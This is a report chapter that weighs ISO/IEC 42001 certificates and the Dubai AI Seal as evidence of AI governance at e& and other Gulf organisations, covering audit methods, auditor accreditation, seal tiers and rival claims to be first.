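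## Certificates and seals as evidence of AI governance in the Gulf

In October 2026 an outside auditor certified etisalat UAE, e&'s home operator, under ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 international standard covers AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies and processes for handling AI. The certificate is the best independent evidence available on AI governance in the group, because almost everything else known about it comes from e& or IBM. e& also holds the top rating under the Dubai AI Seal, but that rating mostly reflects a company's contribution to Dubai's economy.

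### The home operator's certificate

The auditor was LRQA, a British company that certifies management systems. Al Bayan's *اتصالات الإمارات تصبح أول مشغل بالشرق الأوسط وشمال أفريقيا ينال آيزو* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, describes a system with rules on accountability, risk and impact assessment, transparency, human oversight and performance. etisalat UAE says the system covers the whole company rather than a few projects. Marwan Bin Shakar, its technology chief, said the standard lets the operator develop AI on a large scale under consistent controls.

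The report doesn't give the certificate's exact scope, meaning the activities and sites it covers. Under the standard, a company sets its own scope, so a phone company could certify the AI that runs its network and leave out the model that decides who gets a handset on credit. WAM writes that staff now have one framework for building, deploying and monitoring "relevant" AI applications, but doesn't specify which ones. A customer could ask LRQA, because accredited auditors must disclose a client's certified scope on request.

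The certificate belongs to the UAE operating company. The announcement does not extend it to the software that closes money-laundering alerts at e& money or to the roughly 350 models at e& Egypt, which are in other parts of the group.

The announcement also doesn't mention IBM. It credits the operator's technology, AI engineering and corporate excellence departments, along with the business teams responsible for each use case. Those teams may well keep their records in watsonx.governance, but the standard doesn't require any particular software. A small company could probably pass with well-kept spreadsheets. The certificate therefore can't be counted as a result of the January 2025 agreement.

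### What the auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a guide from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. An auditor usually begins with the documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether staff follow them. The auditor checks who is responsible for each AI system, whether anyone assessed what it could do to customers, and whether managers corrected problems when they occurred. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditor returns at least once a year in between.

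In such an audit, the auditor does not normally test the model to find out whether it is accurate, fair or safe. For the invented instalment model, which approved one group of customers at 0.70 times the rate of another, the auditor could ask for the approval, the impact assessment and the fairness result. If the company's own policy set a minimum ratio of 0.80 and nobody had acted on the breach, the auditor should report a failure to follow the policy. But the standard itself sets no minimum for fairness or accuracy, so if a manager had accepted the 0.70 and written down the reasons, the company could pass its audit and the model could go on refusing the same people.

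LRQA concedes part of this. In February 2026, it wrote that "documentation alone does not prove your controls work" when introducing an article on penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The statement is correct, though it also serves as advertising because LRQA sells penetration tests.

Auditors also check only a sample of files. Suppose an operator has 400 models on its register, ten of them without an impact assessment, and the auditor opens 20 files at random. The auditor misses the problem only if all ten are among the 380 files the auditor didn't open.

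Chance of missing all ten = (380 ÷ 400) × (379 ÷ 399) × … × (371 ÷ 391) ≈ 0.60

The auditor would probably find nothing wrong. A good auditor improves the odds of finding a problem by choosing the riskiest systems rather than a random sample, but this works only if the register is complete and its risk ratings are honest.

### Who checks the auditor

Organisations pay the companies that audit them for certification, so an auditor with a revenue target has a reason to keep its clients happy. LRQA, for example, expects its AI, digital assurance and cybersecurity services to bring in £200 million a year by 2030, at least a fifth of its revenue, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification* (2025).

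Accreditation is meant to counter this. An accreditation authority examines the auditor, and its approval, according to UKAS, confirms that the auditor is competent, impartial and consistent enough to certify others. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditors, forbids them to consult on the management systems they certify. In 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements specific to AI. UKAS staff also watch auditors at work, and in September 2025 UKAS reported that it was doing so in Britain, the United States, China and India.

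Auditors were selling certificates well before these checks were in place. The Swiss inspection company SGS says it issued the first one in October 2023, against the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Unifonic achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI management*, 2025). BSI (2024), the British standards and certification company, announced accreditation from the Dutch authority, RvA, on 9 December 2024. The British authority, UKAS, took almost another year. In September 2025 LRQA was one of seven auditors near the end of UKAS's pilot programme. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation, and LRQA announced its own on 6 February 2026.

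LRQA therefore had its accreditation about eight months before etisalat UAE announced its certificate. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued that November, confirms that LRQA may certify organisations that develop, provide or use AI, including outside Britain.

A certificate issued before accreditation still has some value. LRQA's auditors may have worked in the same way before UKAS approved them, but a customer had only LRQA's word for it. In a press release reposted by the Association for Advancing Automation as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI had just gained an advantage over those competitors, which is a reason to discount the phrase but not the underlying worry.

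### What the Dubai AI Seal rewards

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of the government's Dubai Future Foundation, launched the Dubai AI Seal on 20 January 2025, two days before e& and IBM announced their agreement in Davos. Any technology company with a Dubai licence that sells AI products or services can apply free of charge. Each seal has a serial number that buyers can use to check that it is genuine.

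The original criteria for the AI Seal were about a company's business. Dubai Protocol's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'* (2025) lists the company's activities and services, its number of AI specialists, its current and future projects, and its partnerships. A later summary from the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence adds "data security, transparency, and accountability standards", but doesn't explain what an applicant has to prove. Applicants also describe what they do with AI, such as whether they sell it as a product or only use it inside another service, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *United Arab Emirates*.

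Successful companies receive one of six tiers, which from lowest to highest are E, D, C, B, A and S. According to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's official page, *Dubai AI Seal*, the tiers reflect "the level of economic contribution", with S for the greatest impact on Dubai's AI economy. A small company with excellent safeguards could therefore rank below a large one with ordinary safeguards.

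e& and IBM were both among the first companies to receive Tier S, in April 2025. By then 325 companies had applied, according to Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*. Dena Almansoori, e&'s AI chief at the time, said the award "validates the rigorous AI standards we uphold". The centre may have looked at those standards, but the tier doesn't grade them. The award also came only three months after the Davos announcement, long before e& had finished rolling out the IBM platform.

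e& enterprise received Tier S in its own right that November. Its press release, printed as Mid-East.Info's *e& enterprise earns Tier S* (2025), presents the tier as a sign of "exceptional governance" and mentions more than 200 AI use cases in government, banking, utilities and other sectors. That is a sales figure for systems deployed with customers, not a count of the AI systems e& itself uses.

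The seal matters commercially because Dubai's government buys a lot of technology. In October 2025 the emirate's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to seal holders. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* uses the word "urged" but also tells those bodies to inform suppliers of the "requirement" to get the seal, so suppliers would be unwise to treat it as optional. Nayeem (2026), in *Is your Dubai AI business certified?*, still described the seal as a way into government contracts. Its value outside Dubai is less certain, because Baker McKenzie's lawyers could not yet tell whether the other emirates or the federal government would recognise it.

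The seal does address a real problem, since some companies sell ordinary software, or even human labour, as AI. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) describes an American start-up whose founder allegedly advertised an AI shopping app that workers in the Philippines and Romania were operating by hand. Checking that a supplier has real AI staff and projects would help buyers avoid such products. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, told the newspaper that Dubai had the right idea, but warned that certification could become "a box-ticking exercise".

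### Overlapping claims to be first

etisalat UAE's announcement calls it the first telecom operator in the Middle East and North Africa to hold the certificate. The English version, in TradeArabia's *etisalat UAE first in Mena to get ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), refers to "accredited certification". That adjective could decide the matter, since an operator that used an unaccredited auditor would not count as a competitor. The claim may be true, but it comes from the company.

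Other organisations in the Gulf make similar claims, and some are hard to reconcile. Emirates Health Services, a federal body that runs public hospitals and clinics, was the first organisation LRQA assessed against the standard, according to LRQA's *Emirates Health Services becomes the first organisation to be assessed*. TradeArabia's *EHS achieves ISO certification for AI Management System* describes the UAE as the first country in the world to receive the certification from LRQA, which means only that LRQA's first client was Emirati. LRQA was citing the assessment by June 2025, at least seven months before gaining its own accreditation. The health service did have a practical reason to want the audit, because it uses AI in medical imaging, where a missed finding can harm a patient.

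Rasheed's *UAE Ministry of Interior becomes first federal entity to achieve ISO AI* reports that the ministry later announced it was the first federal entity with the certificate, also from LRQA. The health service is a federal entity too. The ministry's certificate covers it as a developer, provider and user of AI, so it may have been the first federal entity certified for all three roles, but the headline omits that condition.

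Ali's *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification* describes Dubai's residency directorate, which handles visas and passport control, as the first entity of any kind in the UAE to be certified. BSI issued the certificate under the Dutch accreditation, so the directorate, unlike the health service, had an accredited auditor. Dubai Police were more careful and claimed only to be "one of the first government entities globally". Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Awarded ISO Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management System* names the holder as the force's artificial intelligence department and the auditor as Bureau Veritas, a French company. That certificate doesn't necessarily cover a detective elsewhere in the force who uses AI on a case.

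In Saudi Arabia, SGS had certified Unifonic, a private company that makes customer communication software, by November 2025. Four months later, BSI published *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026), about the kingdom's standards authority. In the text below the headline, BSI claims only that the authority was the first Saudi organisation to get the certificate from BSI itself.

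The most recent example is the Dubai International Financial Centre, the free zone that already has binding rules on autonomous systems. On 17 November 2026 it became the first financial centre in the world to get the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026). Al-Ittihad's *«دبي المالي العالمي» ينال شهادة «الأيزو» لإدارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes it as the first to get the certificate across three areas: using, producing and providing AI.

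Almost any organisation can be first in a narrow enough category, and the order in which organisations passed their audits doesn't show how well they govern AI. A buyer would learn more from the scope of each certificate and the auditor's accreditation status on the day the certificate was issued.

### Discipline or reputation

There is a good case that certificates change how organisations behave. According to SGS, Unifonic had trouble cataloguing its AI assets, getting different teams to work together and fitting governance into existing processes. The catalogue matters most, because later checks miss any system it leaves out. A company can put off this dull work for years, but an audit date sets a deadline. Yearly audit visits then make it harder to let the catalogue lapse, because the auditor can suspend the certificate.

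Certification by LRQA also benefits etisalat UAE because the Emirati state both controls and regulates the operator, while LRQA answers to an accreditation authority in Britain. LRQA depends on the operator's fees but has no stake in the country's AI strategy.

One reason for scepticism is that certificate holders' announcements consist mostly of praise from the holder, the auditor or both. etisalat UAE's announcement doesn't include the number of AI systems in scope, the faults LRQA found or any project that changed as a result. Neither auditors nor their clients gain much by publishing faults, because auditors use their clients' success to sell more audits, and clients use the certificate to sell AI services or to please a government that wants to lead in AI.

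Both readings can be true of the same certificate. The audit may have forced etisalat UAE to fix its records, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that an accredited auditor found a working management system within a scope the operator chose. That is still considerably more than Tier S can support. The operator could easily strengthen the evidence by publishing that scope, the number of systems it covers and the number of faults LRQA asked it to correct.

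Financial supervisors can require more of companies than a certifier such as LRQA can, since LRQA can withhold a certificate but cannot stop a company from using a model. In September 2024, Qatar's central bank issued an AI guideline for the banks and other firms it licenses. The guideline holds their boards and senior managers responsible for AI and requires them to get the central bank's approval before they launch a high-risk system, such as one that decides on loans.
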